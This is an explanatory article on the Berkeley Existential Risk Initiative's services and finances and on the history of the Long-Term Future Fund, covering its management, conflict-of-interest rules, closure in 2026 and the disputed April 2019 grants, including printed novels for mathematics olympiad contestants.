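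People who like a free service are more likely to answer a survey about it, and more than half of those BERI asked did not reply. If BERI made no difference to any project of the 30 who did not reply, the first two figures would fall to 17 and 26 per cent, which is still a substantial effect. A harder problem is that the respondents were guessing what would have happened without BERI. They were also counting projects, and a project can be a conference, a software purchase or a year of an engineer's work. The survey is good evidence that BERI saved researchers time and trouble, but much weaker evidence that they made discoveries sooner, because nobody compared the output of groups that had BERI's help with that of similar groups that did not.

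### What it costs and who pays

BERI's tax returns show how unevenly money arrived:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8.3 million | $0.7 million |
| 2018 | $1.7 million | $3.8 million |
| 2019 | $0.9 million | $3.5 million |
| 2020 | $2.0 million | $2.8 million |
| 2021 | $2.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 2022 | $6.9 million | $3.4 million |
| 2023 | $7.3 million | $7.0 million |
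| 2024 | $5.8 million | $7.6 million |

BERI's early spending figures are a poor measure of its services, because it also distributed grants for Jaan Tallinn until 2019. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that he gave BERI about $5 million for that purpose in December 2017. BERI spent about $8 million in its first three years, while its services to university groups had cost little more than $1 million by May 2020.

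BERI spent $413,157 on management in 2024, or 5.5 per cent of its spending, according to the return on Siviq. This understates the cost of administration, because much of BERI's work for its clients is administrative and the return lists it as programme work. The low figure still suggests the model became cheaper to run as it grew. BERI also earned $673,250 from programme services that year, so some of its clients or partners evidently pay.

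Most of BERI's money has come from a few funders. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million from SFF and about $5 million from everyone else, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's article on BERI. SFF's money is also mainly Tallinn's, so he supplied about half of the total, though BERI passed much of his share on to other organisations.

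BERI's funding remained concentrated. Grantable, a database compiled from tax filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024 from only nine funders. Almost two-thirds of the money came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds donor-advised funds for many donors, so the filings do not show how many people decided on those grants. BERI's *Transparency* page names donors only with their permission.

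BERI's reliance on a few rich donors hurt it when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid a huge fraud. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by FTX's founders, had given BERI at least $100,000 by that July. In February 2024 Elizabeth Cooper, then BERI's deputy director, announced that BERI had returned all its FTX money. Its 2023 tax return lists $389,745 in returned grants, probably most or all of it FTX money. The repayment was large for BERI, which ended that year with only $697,155 free of donors' restrictions.

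Restrictions on its money make BERI more dependent on large funders. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $4.3 million, but donors had earmarked $3.4 million of that for particular purposes. The remaining $891,498 would have covered about two years of management costs, or six weeks of total spending. BERI could therefore survive for some time after losing a large funder, but many of the people it employs for university groups might lose their jobs.

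### Staff whom the university does not employ

A university that accepts BERI's help has people working in its laboratories under contract to BERI. A professor directs an engineer's daily work, but only BERI can discipline or dismiss the engineer. If the engineer complains about the professor, the university and BERI each have part of the authority to deal with the complaint. BERI has a code of conduct for its staff and contractors and offers an outside mediator who takes anonymous complaints.

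University policies usually settle who owns an employee's inventions and code, but they may not cover an outsider's, so BERI and the university also have to agree on ownership in writing. They face a similar question about equipment. BERI's accounts for 2024 show equipment that cost $708,508, probably including CHAI's cluster. If the collaboration ended badly, a Berkeley research group might find that it did not own the computers it relied on.

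Employment law limits how informal the arrangement can be. Since 2020, a California statute has generally treated a worker as an employee unless the hirer can show otherwise, for instance that the worker is free from its control and runs an independent business. An engineer who spends all week on one laboratory's code under a professor's direction would often count as an employee. BERI then has to pay employment taxes and provide an employee's legal protections, and it loses some of the flexibility that made contractors attractive in 2017.

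University procedures are slow, but they exist partly to protect donors and the public from waste and favouritism. A purchasing office may ask why a laboratory needs a new computer, or who stands to gain from a contract. When a professor asks a friendly charity such as BERI to buy the computer instead, the charity has to do that checking. BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy and publishes its accounts, but its board had only three voting members in 2024.

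Outside help also doesn't make the university itself faster. One respondent to the 2022 survey lost BERI's support after leaving an eligible organisation and had to move the work to another provider. BERI can get round a slow personnel office, but a university group still needs its university's permission to exist. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

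### BERI in 2026

Elizabeth Cooper succeeded Bernath as executive director, apparently around the end of 2024, since that year's tax return gives both the title. In 2026 she reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants during 2025. According to its home page, BERI has spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017. The page now describes two services, university collaborations and fiscal sponsorship, the second of which lets BERI take on projects without university backing.

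BERI still provides its original service in much the same form. For example, it was recruiting an assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton, to work ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. Pay for the first six months would total about $9,000 to $13,000, and an extension would depend on raising more money. A university's full hiring procedure makes little sense for a post like this.

Running many such arrangements has made BERI's own work more complicated. Its 2026 advertisement for a deputy director lists international payments, contractor rules, intellectual property, audits and tax filings. BERI expects the deputy to spend only about a third of their time helping collaborators directly, and to be able to run the organisation within two years. Cooper wrote that the job covered what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation, which suggests that BERI still depends on very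 few people.

BERI shows some signs of strain. It published no blog posts in the almost two years before 2026, and in July 2025 the latest annual report on its transparency page was for 2023. Cause IQ, another site that compiles charity data, listed BERI's California charity registration as delinquent on 5 March 2025, a status that bars a charity from operating or raising money in the state. The usual cause is late paperwork or an unpaid fee, and BERI remained eligible for tax-deductible gifts, but the lapse is still a concern because researchers rely on BERI to handle their paperwork.

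## How the Long-Term Future Fund was run, 2017–2026

BERI helped people who already belonged to a university group. People with small projects and no institution needed grants, and the LTFF eventually became one of the main places to apply for them. It made only one grant in its first year and a half.

CEA built EA Funds in early 2017 while at Y Combinator, an American start-up programme. Like the donor lotteries, EA Funds was meant to spare most donors the work of research, but CEA chose the decision-makers for their expertise instead of drawing them at random. It opened four funds and took all the managers from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell.

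### One manager with another job

Nick Beckstead managed the LTFF and a sister fund for building the effective altruism movement. His main job was at Open Philanthropy, where he recommended grants on global catastrophic risks. In a statement for CEA's *EA Funds – An update from CEA* (2018), he said the original idea was to use the LTFF for grants that he wanted to make but could not make through Open Philanthropy, and that this would take him little extra time. The grant to BERI in March 2017 emptied the fund, and Beckstead did not make another until August 2018, almost 17 months later.

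Donations accumulated in the meantime, helped by supporters who had made money on cryptocurrency. Evan Gaensbauer's *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, a forum post from July 2018, is the best record of the complaints. It cites a count by another forum user, Henry Stanley, of $348,167 unspent in the LTFF, or 95 per cent of what donors had given. By April 2018 the reported balance was over $1 million. Stanley objected that CEA held the money as cash, earned no interest on it and had no schedule for spending it. He added that organisations in the movement valued a donation a year away at 12 per cent less than one today. By that measure, a year's delay on $348,167 cost about $42,000, nearly three times what the fund had paid out.

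In an April 2018 update, Beckstead said he was a few months behind his unpublished schedule and promised to allocate all the fund's money by 1 July. He was not reviewing unsolicited requests from small new projects because he had no time to vet them properly. He worried less about wasting money than about funding a weak project that might represent an important idea badly or last long enough to keep a better project from replacing it. He expected to make grants about once a year, to organisations he already knew, and he referred small projects to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme. When Gaensbauer checked in July, EA Grants was closed to applications.

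The LTFF's web page had given donors a different impression. Under reasons not to donate, it warned people who preferred established organisations that the manager had a record of funding newer ones, which was "likely to continue". Gaensbauer asked donors to stop giving until CEA changed the management. Beckstead replied in the comments that "may" would have been more accurate than "likely", and that he had missed the error. He had met fewer new organisations worth funding than he expected, and Open Philanthropy's budget for the area had grown faster than expected. He could therefore make most of the grants he wanted in his main job there, where he had more money to give.

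Beckstead's job at Open Philanthropy does not fully explain the delay, because Lewis Bollard also worked there and paid out about $750,000 from the Animal Welfare Fund in March and April 2018. Bollard found more uses for the extra money than Beckstead did. Beckstead could have searched for small projects outside Open Philanthropy's reach, but he thought his time was better spent on larger grants. He may well have been right, but the LTFF's donors did not get the service they thought they were paying for.

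CEA admitted its share of the blame in August. It had moved staff off EA Funds early in 2018, while the platform was running steadily, and had said nothing publicly because it wanted to have good news first. Its published balances were also unreliable because they counted donations that people had reported but not yet sent, including some large ones entered by visitors trying out the website.

### The payout of August 2018

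Beckstead's last grants totalled $917,002. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), which gives the payout date as 15 August, lists $488,994 for MIRI, $174,021 for the Center for Applied Rationality, $162,537 for CEA and $91,450 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Beckstead said he chose these organisations in large part because he had wanted to make larger Open Philanthropy grants in these areas and had been unable to. Open Philanthropy had recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI in 2017, and the new grant added about 39 per cent to one year's share of that.

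He briefly explained what the money might do, such as paying for better electronics or childcare so that staff could work more productively. In a comment that Gaensbauer posted, an anonymous critic wondered whether using one paragraph and four bullet points to explain more than $1 million across the two funds was a joke or an insult. Gaensbauer defended spending on staff but pointed out that donors could have guessed these recipients without a fund manager. Another commenter concluded that giving to the LTFF had become roughly equivalent to giving to Open Philanthropy. One donor disagreed and was glad to leave the choice to someone who had years of experience and spent every working day on the question.

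The donor's argument is a good reason to trust Beckstead's choices, but not a reply to the complaint that Open Philanthropy already had the benefit of his judgement. The payout also involved an obvious conflict of interest, which drew less attention at the time. CEA housed the LTFF, and 80,000 Hours was legally part of CEA, so the fund's host received $253,987, or 28 per cent of the payout.

Beckstead had told CEA in April that he was interested in leaving, and the search for successors began in late May, before Gaensbauer's post. He recommended choosing people who had no other way to make most of their grants. CEA agreed, and said it had begun to worry about drawing every manager from the same two organisations.

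### A committee of volunteers

CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named the new committee in October 2018. Matt Fallshaw, a co-founder of the bag company Bellroy, chaired it, and the other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation. CEA expected five people to put in more total effort than one, to know more potential applicants and to have time to publish their reasons. It thought the greatest danger was that a group would fail to agree. CEA kept a single manager for its global development fund as a rough comparison.

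The committee members were unpaid and made grants alongside other work. They planned three rounds a year, open to anyone. The first application period was very short because they wanted to finish before the December giving season, yet EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) reports more than 50 requests from small projects. The members would have liked to give these projects about $250,000 but had only about $120,000. They paid out $95,500 because they ran out of time to evaluate some promising requests. From this they estimated that they could usefully give $800,000 a year to small projects, or about $2 million a year in total if established organisations received the other 60 per cent.

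The table shows how the payouts grew, using the total EA Funds published for each round except the rest of 2020. That figure is the $1.4 million EA Funds reported for the whole year minus the year's other payouts in the table.

| Payout date | Total | Recipients | Who led the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2017 | $14,838 | 1 | Beckstead alone |
| 15 August 2018 | $917,002 | 4 | Beckstead alone |
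| 30 November 2018 | $95,500 | 5 | Fallshaw |
| 21 March 2019 | $875,150 | 21 | Fallshaw |
| 31 August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | Wage |
| 22 November 2019 | $466,000 | 15 | Wage |
| Rest of 2020 | About $500,000 | – | Wage |
| 4 September 2020 | $394,200 | 12 | Wage |
| 29 November 2020 | Up to $505,000 | 11 | Wage |
| 2 April 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 | Asya Bergal |

These payouts total about $5.8 million, a sixth of the nearly $35 million that the LTFF granted in its lifetime. The fund therefore granted most of its money after spring 2021.

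### From application to payment

By 2019, the managers entered every application in a shared spreadsheet, where each of them could vote and suggest a sum. They then discussed the applications and tried to reach a consensus, though any one of them could veto a grant. The managers only made recommendations. CEA decided whether to pay, because the money belonged to it and it was legally responsible for how the money was spent.

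Habryka wrote in 2020 that one manager usually investigated a grant while the others provided basic oversight, and that the whole group could seldom spend more than an hour on it. For most requests, only one or two members knew enough about the project or the applicant to form their own opinion.

EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists two grants that the fund's managers recommended and CEA did not pay. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to help people in the community avoid burnout. CEA first found that the request did not meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA turned it down as outside the fund's historical scope. CEA was therefore judging what donors had agreed to support as well as checking the law. The other grant was $28,000 to give novels to winners of mathematics competitions, and CEA was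 still deciding when a private donor paid for it. A private donor also paid for Lee's project.

The fund's budget was also unpredictable in the same round. After applications had been open for a month, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks. Without that donation, they could not have made most of the $875,150 in grants they gave.

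The committee soon began to lose members. CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) announced that Fallshaw was leaving and Wage was taking the chair that summer. One of the remaining managers cited Fallshaw's commitments at Bellroy and MIRI in a comment, and said the fund had taken more time than Fallshaw expected. One reader complained that new managers seemed to appear more often than grants. The volunteers had brought the LTFF knowledge that Beckstead had no time to acquire, but they too had other jobs. By the time of EA Funds' November 2019 report, the managers no longer had time to explain their choices fully, since they were also busy with reorganisation, fundraising and an argument over the fund's scope.

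### Conflicts of interest

In the April 2019 round, Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, who was working alone on a way to prove what a particular AI system can and cannot represent internally. Zhu disclosed in the published explanation that the two had founded a software company together, where Srinivasan had been chief technology officer. Zhu's stated reasons were that the research looked promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from talking to him. Researchers at MIRI would assess the work later.

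Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for two other $30,000 grants in that round. A MIRI researcher had also recommended one of those grantees, David Girardo. The explanation of Srinivasan's grant includes no such outside opinion and omits whether Zhu voted, so donors knew about Zhu's tie to Srinivasan but could not tell how much the decision depended on it. Nothing suggests that Zhu acted in bad faith. A former business partner may know better than anyone how capable a person is, but that closeness also makes it hard to judge the person objectively.

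After the August 2019 grants were published, one of the managers answered a reader's question about how they handled conflicts of interest. Anyone who saw a possible conflict, their own or a colleague's, commented beside the application in the spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the person should withdraw from the vote. So far they had always agreed with that person's own view. If a conflicted vote had affected the result, they described the conflict in the published explanation, and sometimes a second manager added an assessment. They had done this for one August recipient whom Zhu knew. The manager also saw the veto as a safeguard, because any member who distrusted a colleague's recommendation could block it.

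These practices were informal, and the managers had no firm definition of a conflict of interest. They had never overruled a colleague, which may reflect good judgement but may also reflect a small group's reluctance to challenge one another. The veto was also a weak safeguard, because a manager who knew nothing about an applicant had little basis for using it.

Habryka put a draft conflict-of-interest policy up for discussion in *Request for Feedback* (February 2020). CEA was already drafting general rules for managers who worked for an applicant or had a financial tie to one, and Habryka's draft added rules for personal relationships. Habryka expected many grants to go to people the managers knew, so the draft relied mainly on disclosure. The interim policy that EA Funds later adopted relied mainly on managers recusing themselves, as the table shows.

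| Manager's tie to the applicant | Habryka's draft | EA Funds' interim policy |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic partner, now or within the past year | Withdraw | Withdraw, and colleagues vote where the manager cannot see |
| Housemate | Disclose to the public | Withdraw by default |
| Close friend | Disclose | Withdraw by default |
| Joint project worth $10,000 or 50 hours of work | Disclose | Withdraw by default if the working relationship is close |
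| Ordinary friend | No duty | Withdraw if the friendship could seriously bias judgement |
| Telling donors about a conflict | Expected in most cases | Optional |

Habryka's draft would have required roughly what Zhu did in 2019, which several readers thought was too little. One wanted managers to withdraw over any close friendship or active collaboration. Another argued that withdrawing has little downside, since the manager can still tell colleagues what they know before leaving them to vote, and that it forces someone else to investigate.

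Habryka answered that the managers could not work this way. If only one of them understood a project and that person withdrew, the others would either drop the grant or take the absent colleague's word for it while appearing to decide independently. Strict rules would also penalise managers and good researchers for getting to know each other. He said Open Philanthropy had accepted such risks when its staff helped plan the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and then evaluated the center's grant. He preferred to keep the informed person's vote and seek more outside references.

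A reader replied that Open Philanthropy was a poor model because its few main donors could ask questions in private, while the LTFF's many donors had to rely on what the managers published, like shareholders in a public company. Another reader pointed out that the policy achieves nothing if a manager with a conflict of interest effectively makes the decision anyway.

The dispute was largely about time. Habryka was probably right that an hour of joint discussion per grant was too short for the others to reconstruct a colleague's knowledge. But the LTFF could have paid an outside reviewer for the few grants that raised a serious conflict of interest, at a small cost compared with a $30,000 award. Habryka's own suggestion of more references would also have brought in outside opinions. Some donors surveyed in 2020 were also concerned, and EA Funds promised stricter rules on grants to managers'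 acquaintances.

Under the interim policy, a manager with a conflict of interest took no part in the discussion or the vote, and lost access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. The manager could still act as a referee. If nobody else could judge the application, EA Funds tried to pass it to another competent grantmaker. If that failed, the chair and the head of EA Funds could let the conflicted manager evaluate it, since they preferred a biased evaluation to none. A manager could lose the position for a serious breach of the policy.

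Managers' duties became clearer, but donors were no longer entitled to learn of every conflict of interest. Managers still published many of them. EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) records that Adam Gleave recused himself from a $75,000 grant to CHAI, where he was a doctoral student, and that Bergal recused herself from a $75,000 grant to AI Impacts, where she was a contractor. In 2021 Evan Hubinger stayed out of the vote on a $60,000 grant to a researcher he was mentoring.

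### More applicants and new managers

Gleave and Bergal had joined in 2020, after Zhu left. Gleave had won a donor lottery two years earlier, and EA Funds cited his report on that money as evidence of his careful judgement. They brought technical knowledge that the committee needed because most of its grants concerned AI. Vollmer, until then an adviser, became head of EA Funds, which began to operate separately from CEA's other work but stayed in the same legal entity.

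Donors were only moderately pleased with the LTFF. In the 2020 survey, they gave an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend. Some said they were satisfied but had no friends who cared about the far future. Others were surprised at how much money went to AI, so EA Funds stopped suggesting a default split between its funds and made donors choose their own.

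Applications tripled in the next round. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) attributes this mainly to better publicity, especially through the 80,000 Hours job board, and says the number of good applications doubled. The managers supported ten projects with up to $355,000. Outside the regular round, they offered up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, to take a doctorate at Cambridge. He had missed the university's funding deadline and would otherwise have had to wait a year.

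One of the ten grants, of up to $40,000, went to a doctoral student who did not want a public report. The managers had learned that their detailed reports put some people off applying, but donors can't check an anonymous grant for favouritism. So they asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no role at the fund, to review the case. He thought the grant was clearly justified. All the managers had also approved it, and none had a conflict of interest. A similar outside review would have made the Srinivasan grant easier to defend.

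Early in 2021, EA Funds replaced its informal way of choosing managers. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Vollmer and Deere, 2021) describes a private search across three funds that drew 66 new candidates. At least two reviewers read most candidates' trial evaluations without knowing who had written them. Successful candidates received two-year terms. EA Funds kept the search private because it doubted that it could vet strangers for a job with access to money and confidential data, although it recognised that relying on references could produce an echo chamber.

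Bergal became chair, with Gleave and Habryka as the other regular members. Hubinger, Daniel Eth and Ozzie Gooen joined as guest managers for one round. Bergal had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy, and Beckstead sat on the panel that made the appointments. EA Funds expected the benefits of Bergal's two roles to outweigh the drawbacks. Still, the appointment was odd, because less than three years earlier Beckstead had advised CEA to find managers who could not make their grants elsewhere.

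The new team's first report, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795, more than the LTFF had spent in the whole of 2020. The managers scored each application, and four of the six gave the highest possible score to John Wentworth's request for $35,000 to study AI alignment. The managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year and asked SFF for up to $1.5 million of it. The LTFF also gave $200,000 to David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge, and if SFF later funded the laboratory, the first $120,000 of that money would go back to the LTFF.

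Gleave's explanations show how a manager might judge whether such grants were worth the money. He guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would let a poorly paid doctoral student work between two and eight more productive hours a week, or about $50 to $200 per extra hour. For a typical junior researcher, he was keen to pay $50 an hour, mildly in favour of paying $100 and inclined to refuse at $200. These limits could move by a factor of four for an exceptional or a weak candidate. The estimate is so rough that it could justify almost any decision in that range, but readers can see which assumption to challenge.

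Open Philanthropy's influence on the LTFF grew, then shrank. In 2022 it supplied a large share of the fund's income while one of its employees chaired the fund. In August 2023 Caleb Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) announced that the two organisations would separate more clearly, that Open Philanthropy would match other people's donations, and that Bergal would step down as chair in October. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was helping to pay EA Funds' running costs but was not funding its grants.

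### Back inside CEA

By then the original CEA had renamed itself Effective Ventures and was splitting up its projects. EA Funds and the project still called CEA decided to leave together as one organisation, aiming for 1 July 2025. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gives a practical reason. EA Funds handled more than $10 million a year and made grants in many countries, but it had only two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. CEA could supply lawyers, accountants and operations staff.

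The merger initially slowed grantmaking. Nobody processed new grant recommendations in June and July 2025, and applicants who missed a 9 May deadline had to wait until at least August. That was a long wait for someone who had left a job and applied for a few months' salary. Each fund's managers still chose the grants, while CEA's staff took over checking that they were legal and vetting the recipients.

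The merger also revived an old conflict of interest. CEA admitted that managers working inside it might favour its interests over those of rival projects, and said it could not remove this bias entirely. But it ruled out using the funds' grants to pay its own running costs, a stricter position than it had taken in 2018. It also promised to consider renaming any fund whose staff changed substantially, and thought the LTFF was the most likely case.

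### Closure and successor

Parikh, who by then led the LTFF, announced in August 2026 that he and the other managers were leaving and that the fund would close. He gave three main reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but noted that his colleagues might not share all of them. First, he thought that grantmaking inside CEA worked best with full-time staff, but that full-time grantmakers seldom form deep views of the field because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. Second, he and the other managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform for distributing grants. Third, he no longer wanted to work within CEA's legal limits when choosing grants.

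Parikh also described how the field had changed since 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety. Other funders now ran large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and many people were interested in how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. He gave these changes as background to the decision, and thought they made grantmaking more exciting. EA Funds opened a successor because it believed small early grants were still scarce.

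About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of three-quarters, about $2.8 million, to fund existing applicants and other projects on the long-term future, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start the successor. Because Habryka ran the platform that would handle the money, the platform waived its 5 per cent fee, worth up to $140,000. A reader welcomed the waiver but said fees were the smaller problem. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, as they had been in 2019.

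EA Funds gave the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, a narrower remit and full-time staff. It pays for early projects on AI safety and governance, and it considers biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker, and Parikh is an adviser. Most grants will be below $150,000, and the fund does not expect to make any above about $1 million. It accepts applications at any time and promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026.

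Parikh did not pass the LTFF's name on, because he thought its reputation belonged to the people who had made its decisions. Giving What We Can reasoned similarly in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It had directed donors' money to the LTFF based on its own evaluation of the fund, and it decided that it could not rely on that evaluation for a new team. Donations it received before October 2026 could still go to the LTFF's final round, late that year. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once the fund has made grants it can assess.

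## The April 2019 grants and the price of candour

The LTFF's donors had no private access to its managers, so they depended on what the managers published. Nick Beckstead had told them very little in August 2018. In April 2019, the committee that replaced him published a report of roughly 14,000 words and answered questions about it in public.

### The round and its two totals

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $923,150 for 23 recipients, almost ten times the previous round's $95,500. Most of the money came from the unexpected donation of about $715,000 that had led the managers to reopen applications. They had roughly a month to consider about 100 applications.

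The final payout was $875,150 to 21 recipients. It excluded two grants, totalling $48,000, that CEA did not pay: $20,000 for Lauren Lee and $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give novels to mathematics olympiad medallists. According to EA Funds, CEA rejected only Lee's project and never ruled on the novels. The lower total therefore doesn't show that CEA agreed with the many readers who disliked the book grant.

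The managers changed their method partway through the round. At first, each manager scored every application from −5 to +5, and they discussed any that had at least one supporter. Some felt that this favoured projects that everybody found vaguely good but nobody found exciting. Each manager then proposed how to spend 15 per cent of the budget, mostly at their own discretion unless a colleague objected. Each also proposed uses for another 45 per cent, and the committee added these further proposals together until the money ran out. The change made little difference to the outcome, adding one grant and excluding another.

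Three organisations accounted for $250,000 of the recommendations, with $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and $50,000 each for MIRI and Ought, a non-profit that tries to put ideas from AI alignment into practice. The other 20 grants were between $10,000 and $70,000 and made up 73 per cent of the money. One commenter judged that neither individual donors nor Open Philanthropy would have found these 20. Without four that other readers had disputed, the share was still 58 per cent. These figures show how far the fund had moved from Beckstead's last payout, which went entirely to well-known organisations, but not whether the unusual grants were good.

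### Short explanations and long ones

The manager most in favour of a grant usually wrote the explanation for it. Helen Toner wrote one, Alex Zhu three, Matt Wage four and Oliver Habryka fifteen. Wage explained a $26,250 grant for a biosecurity meeting in two sentences. He described the meeting in the first and mentioned in the second that the fund had introduced the organiser to some experienced people. Donors could learn where the money went, but not why Wage thought the meeting was worth funding, so they had little to disagree with.

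Habryka thought that funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, and he set out to describe "the real reasons" for his recommendations along with his main doubts. He acknowledged that he could have made a more publicly defensible case for some of the grants, and he apologised in advance that some of his reasoning would be hard to follow.

He recommended the largest grant of the round for CFAR despite describing serious problems there. He wrote that its founding staff and many other early employees had left, that the remaining staff seemed bored by the introductory workshops he valued most, and that it was struggling to attract talented people. He supported the grant because he thought CFAR had done a great deal of good in the past. CFAR had also skipped its autumn fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, and might have had to dismiss staff without a grant. He praised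 MIRI at length but recommended only $50,000 for it because its finances were sound.

A reader asked why CFAR should get so much money without conditions. Habryka replied that an outsider often cannot tell which changes are feasible, and that conditions encourage an organisation to do the minimum and hide its problems. He preferred to give the money unconditionally and say what would affect the next funding decision.

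Stating a doubt also lets readers check it later. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, had asked for $150,000, and Habryka recommended $70,000 because nobody worked on it full-time. A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report (2020), he wrote that Metaculus had found a full-time leader and that he now preferred it to its main rival in some respects. The fund gave it another $65,000. However, Habryka had no time to follow up every grant and planned to look at results mainly when people reapplied, so the fund would learn least about recipients who didn't reapply.

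Habryka was equally open about how the committee chose. When a reader asked why applications had failed, he said some plans looked good but he could not assess the applicant in the time he had. This was probably why the list favoured people the managers had dealt with before, though he had never interacted directly with about six of the recipients he wrote about. He estimated that checking a stranger properly took at least five and often ten extra hours. Doing this for the whole round would have taken about two people working full-time throughout the review period. The reader thought this a reasonable amount of work for giving away nearly $1 million. Habryka answered that few people had the right judgement and were free to do it, and that other funders in the field gave away even more money per member of staff.

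Habryka also offered rejected applicants public feedback, and in at least one case this led him to correct a mistake. He had criticised the EA Hotel, which gave people free lodging in Blackpool, England, while they worked on charitable projects, for seeking publicity too eagerly. Its founder replied that reporters from *The Economist* and *The Times* had turned up uninvited, and that the hotel had since refused about 20 media requests. When Habryka published his feedback, he added a note that he now thought this criticism mostly false, and the founder posted the full reply underneath. If Habryka had kept his reasons private, the hotel might have kept losing support because of the mistaken criticism.

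### The olympiad books

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a free online novel of about 2,000 pages that rewrites J. K. Rowling's story around a boy who approaches magic as a scientist. Yagudin and his colleagues at EA Russia wanted to print copies for organisers to hand out as prizes at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. They expected to reach about 650 teenagers.

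Habryka divided his case into three questions.

1. **What does the book do to its readers?** He said that many leading people in the community had joined after reading it, including some of that round's grant recipients and some of the managers. He also thought that it taught scientific thinking unusually well. Its characters form hypotheses and drop them when they fail, its plot depends on real findings about probability and human error, and an attentive reader can solve its mysteries before the end.
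2. **Are olympiad contestants the right readers?** He expected them to be exceptionally intelligent and still young enough to change their plans. He had also met similar students at SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning, and found them generous and ambitious.
3. **Can the team do it?** He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him or his colleagues, and he called this "the weakest link in the argument". He was reassured that they were working with SPARC and with the group that had already printed the novel in Russian.

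The first answer looks weaker than the third. People who read the book and then joined the community are easy to notice, but hundreds of thousands of others have read it, and most of them presumably did not join. Habryka did not estimate what share of readers the book had influenced, but the share did not have to be large. The median recommendation in the round was $30,000, so the books would have matched the value of a typical grant if one recipient in 650 went on to do comparably valuable work that they would not otherwise have done.

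On the second question, one commenter cited a study by Agarwal and Gaule, which found that olympiad gold medallists are 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best American departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. This supports Habryka's view of the very best contestants, but most of the 650 would not have won gold.

Readers asked why a book that anyone could read free cost $43 a copy. Yagudin explained that each set was four hardback volumes, that $43 was an upper limit, and that he now expected to pay $34 to $40 a set for the first competition and less for the second, larger order. Others doubted that a teenager would want two kilograms of fiction they hadn't asked for, and suggested printing only the opening chapters. Habryka replied that a good first impression on a top contestant was easily worth $50, and that a full set made a more impressive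 prize. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, of whom perhaps one would have read the book from a link. His experience is some evidence that giving people a printed copy works better than sending a link, but very little evidence that giving them four volumes works better than giving them one.

The longest criticism came from a commenter who thought the grant fell short of effective altruism's promise to rely on evidence and careful analysis. The commenter argued that for recruitment, there were cheaper books that explained the movement directly, as well as a free recorded talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. The commenter also argued that these students needed to be taught reasoning less than almost anyone.

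Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund what they believe will work best, even when they cannot easily convey all their evidence, and should then explain as much as they can. The organisers had read the novel and wanted to give it away, and he thought they would see the alternatives as recruiting material. Ben Pace, who worked with Habryka on the discussion site LessWrong, added that being good at olympiad problems is different from thinking clearly about messy questions in the world. He considered the grant one of the safest on the list. Habryka acknowledged in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) that he and Pace had split the first drafts of his explanations in both rounds, then revised them until they matched his views.

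Habryka also told the critic that the grant was not meant to bring olympiad winners into the movement. He cared more about helping them think well and consider the long-term future. But his strongest evidence for the book's influence was that it had brought people into the movement. His evidence that it improves reasoning was mainly his own reading of it and the testimony of people who already admired it. The critic was right that this was thin, though a $28,000 experiment needs less evidence than a large programme would.

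The same critic objected that EA Funds could not both make risky grants and be the standard recommendation for new donors. Habryka pointed out that the fund's website listed its preference for early-stage projects as the first reason not to donate. He hoped his explanations would help people decide whether the fund was right for them.

Some readers worried that teenagers who found the novel badly written, or fan fiction embarrassing, would think less of effective altruism. Habryka saw little danger, because the books would have no obvious connection to the movement. At worst, he thought, some people would dislike the novel or CFAR. Another commenter objected to the report itself, arguing that a fund should make such a grant privately or not at all, however well the discussion went. An anonymous reader soon illustrated the risk with a mocking list that began with $28,000 for "hardback copies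 of fanfiction".

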